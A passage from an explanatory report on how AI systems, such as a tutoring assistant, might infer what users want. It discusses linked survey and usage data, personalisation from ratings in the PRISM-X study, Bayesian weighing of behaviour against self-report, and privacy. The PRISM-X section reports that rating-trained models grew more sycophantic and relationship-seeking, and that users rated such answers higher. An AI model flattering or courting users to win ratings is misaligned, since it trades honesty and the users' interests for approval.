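This comes too late for the first request, but it gives the tutor a better prior for the next one and lets it check its estimated rates. A delayed question can also catch ratings that people would later reverse. Its main drawback is that people drop out. Almost a quarter of Goergen and colleagues' participants did not return for the second round, and students who never reopened the proof may be more likely to ignore a message about it.

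### Survey answers linked to usage records

In 2025, Anthropic compared interviews about AI use with usage records from different people, which made any mismatch hard to interpret. In April 2026, it launched the monthly Economic Index Survey, saying that usage data don't show how people experience the changes AI brings or what they expect next (Anthropic, 2026). It published the first results in June, with survey answers linked to the same people's use of Claude (Anthropic, 2026).

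The company sampled up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June and excluded anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people. It then calculated each person's automation share, the proportion of their sessions in which Claude did a task with little input from them. People with a higher automation share were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and other aspects of work over the next year. They were also more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable. Overall, 68 percent of people said they learned more when using AI, and this figure was roughly the same regardless of automation share.

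This result required both sources, but it doesn't establish that delegating work is harmless to learning. Anthropic points out that people were assessing themselves, and their skills could be eroding without their noticing. Usage records also don't show what people do after a session, so a student who studied a proof for an hour after receiving it would probably count as automating the task. Measurement error may also have flattened a trend in learning, because an automation share based on 20 sessions can easily be wrong by 10 percentage points or more. However, this error did not hide the trend in how people valued their skills.

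Linking the data also doesn't make the sample representative. Only 12 percent of the linked respondents were women, and about 30 percent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers. People enthusiastic about AI may both delegate more to it and expect more from it. The results hardly changed when Anthropic adjusted for how long people had used Claude, a rough measure of enthusiasm, but it could not rule out enthusiasm as the explanation.

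### Personalising models from ratings and statements

An AI system can also use what people say and how they rate its answers to adapt to each of them. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this with 530 people from 52 countries. Two years earlier, these people had described in a few sentences how they wanted AI to behave and had rated answers from various models. They now returned to talk to four models, without knowing which was which:

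- a standard version of Meta's Llama
- a version trained on the pooled ratings of everyone in the original study
- a version trained on the same ratings that also learned a short code for each person
- a version with written instructions about the person, containing either their demographic details alone or those details plus a summary of their stated preferences, past conversations and ratings

The table shows how often people chose each model's first answer as their favourite, and how their ratings of the whole conversation, on a 100-point scale, compared with those for the standard model.

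| Model | First answer chosen | Rating compared with standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard | 22.0% | – |
| Written instructions | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on ratings helped, but most of the benefit came from other people's ratings. The personal code added only about 1.5 points, possibly because people largely like the same things. Some of those things may not be good for them. The trained models were more sycophantic and tried harder to form a relationship with the user, and people gave higher ratings to answers with both traits.

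These results do not show that ratings are better evidence than stated preferences. Only the model with written instructions received stated preferences, and only in one version, which combined them with ratings. That model also gave the shortest answers, and people favoured longer ones. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, most of its disadvantage disappeared, while the model with the personal code still did better than the standard one. They add that written instructions would probably work better with larger, more advanced models.

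The researchers then repeated the experiment with simulated users. GPT-4o played each participant, using their demographic details and what they had written about their values and preferences. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the four models in the same order as people did overall. But it picked the individual's favourite only 32 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Reading the person's real conversations raised this to 40 percent. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 percent of the time, so there was room for much better prediction. In this test, a written profile was a poor substitute for asking the person, though a newer model might do better.

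### When the two sources conflict

Ratings and behaviour often disagreed in Kirk and colleagues' experiment. People's ratings and the amounts they said they would pay indicated the same favourite model 72 percent of the time. These stated measures matched behaviour, such as which model people wrote to first or most, only about 30 to 39 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for two random picks. The ratings could still be right, because someone may write a lot to a model that keeps misunderstanding them.

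Under Bayes' rule, either behaviour or self-report can be the stronger evidence. In the worked example, the request is about 2.7 times as likely from a student who wants to be finished as from one who wants to learn (0.8 / 0.3). If 10 percent of students who want to be finished make the statement, it is 9 times as likely from a learner and outweighs the request. If 60 percent make it, it is only 1.5 times as likely from a learner, and the request outweighs it.

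If nobody has estimated the rates, it makes sense to ask which source is closer to the fact in question. Records should usually carry more weight on what a person did with the system, but not on what they did elsewhere. The person's word should usually carry more weight on what they are about to do, if they gain nothing by misstating it. Neither is a good guide to how much an AI system helped, because measuring that requires a comparison with similar work done without it.

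A sharp conflict between behaviour and self-report may also mean that the observer has left out a motive. A student who asks for the full proof, says "I want to learn" and closes the solution after ten seconds may have been checking a proof they had already finished.

A user's statement can be a decision as well as evidence of their motives. If a student tells an AI tutor, "Just give me the proof, I don't want the explanation", the tutor may say that the explanation would help. But under OpenAI's Model Spec, it should not overrule the student based on a guess about their deeper wishes. A school might still limit what the tutor provides, but it should tell students what the limits are.

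### Privacy and autonomy

Jeon and colleagues write that people "leak information left and right" about what they want, and they hope that robots will learn to use it. Even a neat row of shoes by a door suggests that someone cares about tidiness. Many people would object to a machine that read their homes or messages this way. A student who sends the tutor a request at midnight has agreed to share the request, but hasn't agreed to be judged lazy. If the tutor stores that judgment or passes it to a teacher, it could affect the student long after the assignment, and the student can't correct it if they never see it.

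Kirk and colleagues asked participants how useful and comfortable they found different ways of personalising AI, and how much control each left them. Methods that relied on people's own ratings or stated preferences scored 74.2 out of 100 on average, while methods that inferred preferences from sources such as demographic details, chat history or psychological traits scored 52.5. Participants saw the value of using chat history but felt it reduced their autonomy. They had already agreed to give researchers their preferences twice, so other people may be warier of both approaches.

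The objection also affects accuracy. Some people in Cen and colleagues' survey used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods, partly to avoid being "pigeonholed". People have more reason to disguise their behaviour when a system infers more from it, and disguised behaviour reveals less.

An AI tutor can hardly avoid inferring something about a student's intentions, since even a standard reply assumes something about what the student wants. Asking can also be intrusive if the tutor demands a reason for every request. The tutor can reduce both problems by inferring only what it needs for the next reply, stating any guess that changes the reply and letting the student correct it. For example, it could say, "I've added reasons for each step in case you're revising; tell me if you'd rather have just the proof." The tutor doesn't need to keep a record of the inferred motive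 afterwards, although a designer who wants to estimate likelihoods will be tempted to keep one. Research on linked survey and usage data does need such records, so researchers should ask for separate consent and keep the results away from anyone who grades or employs the participants.
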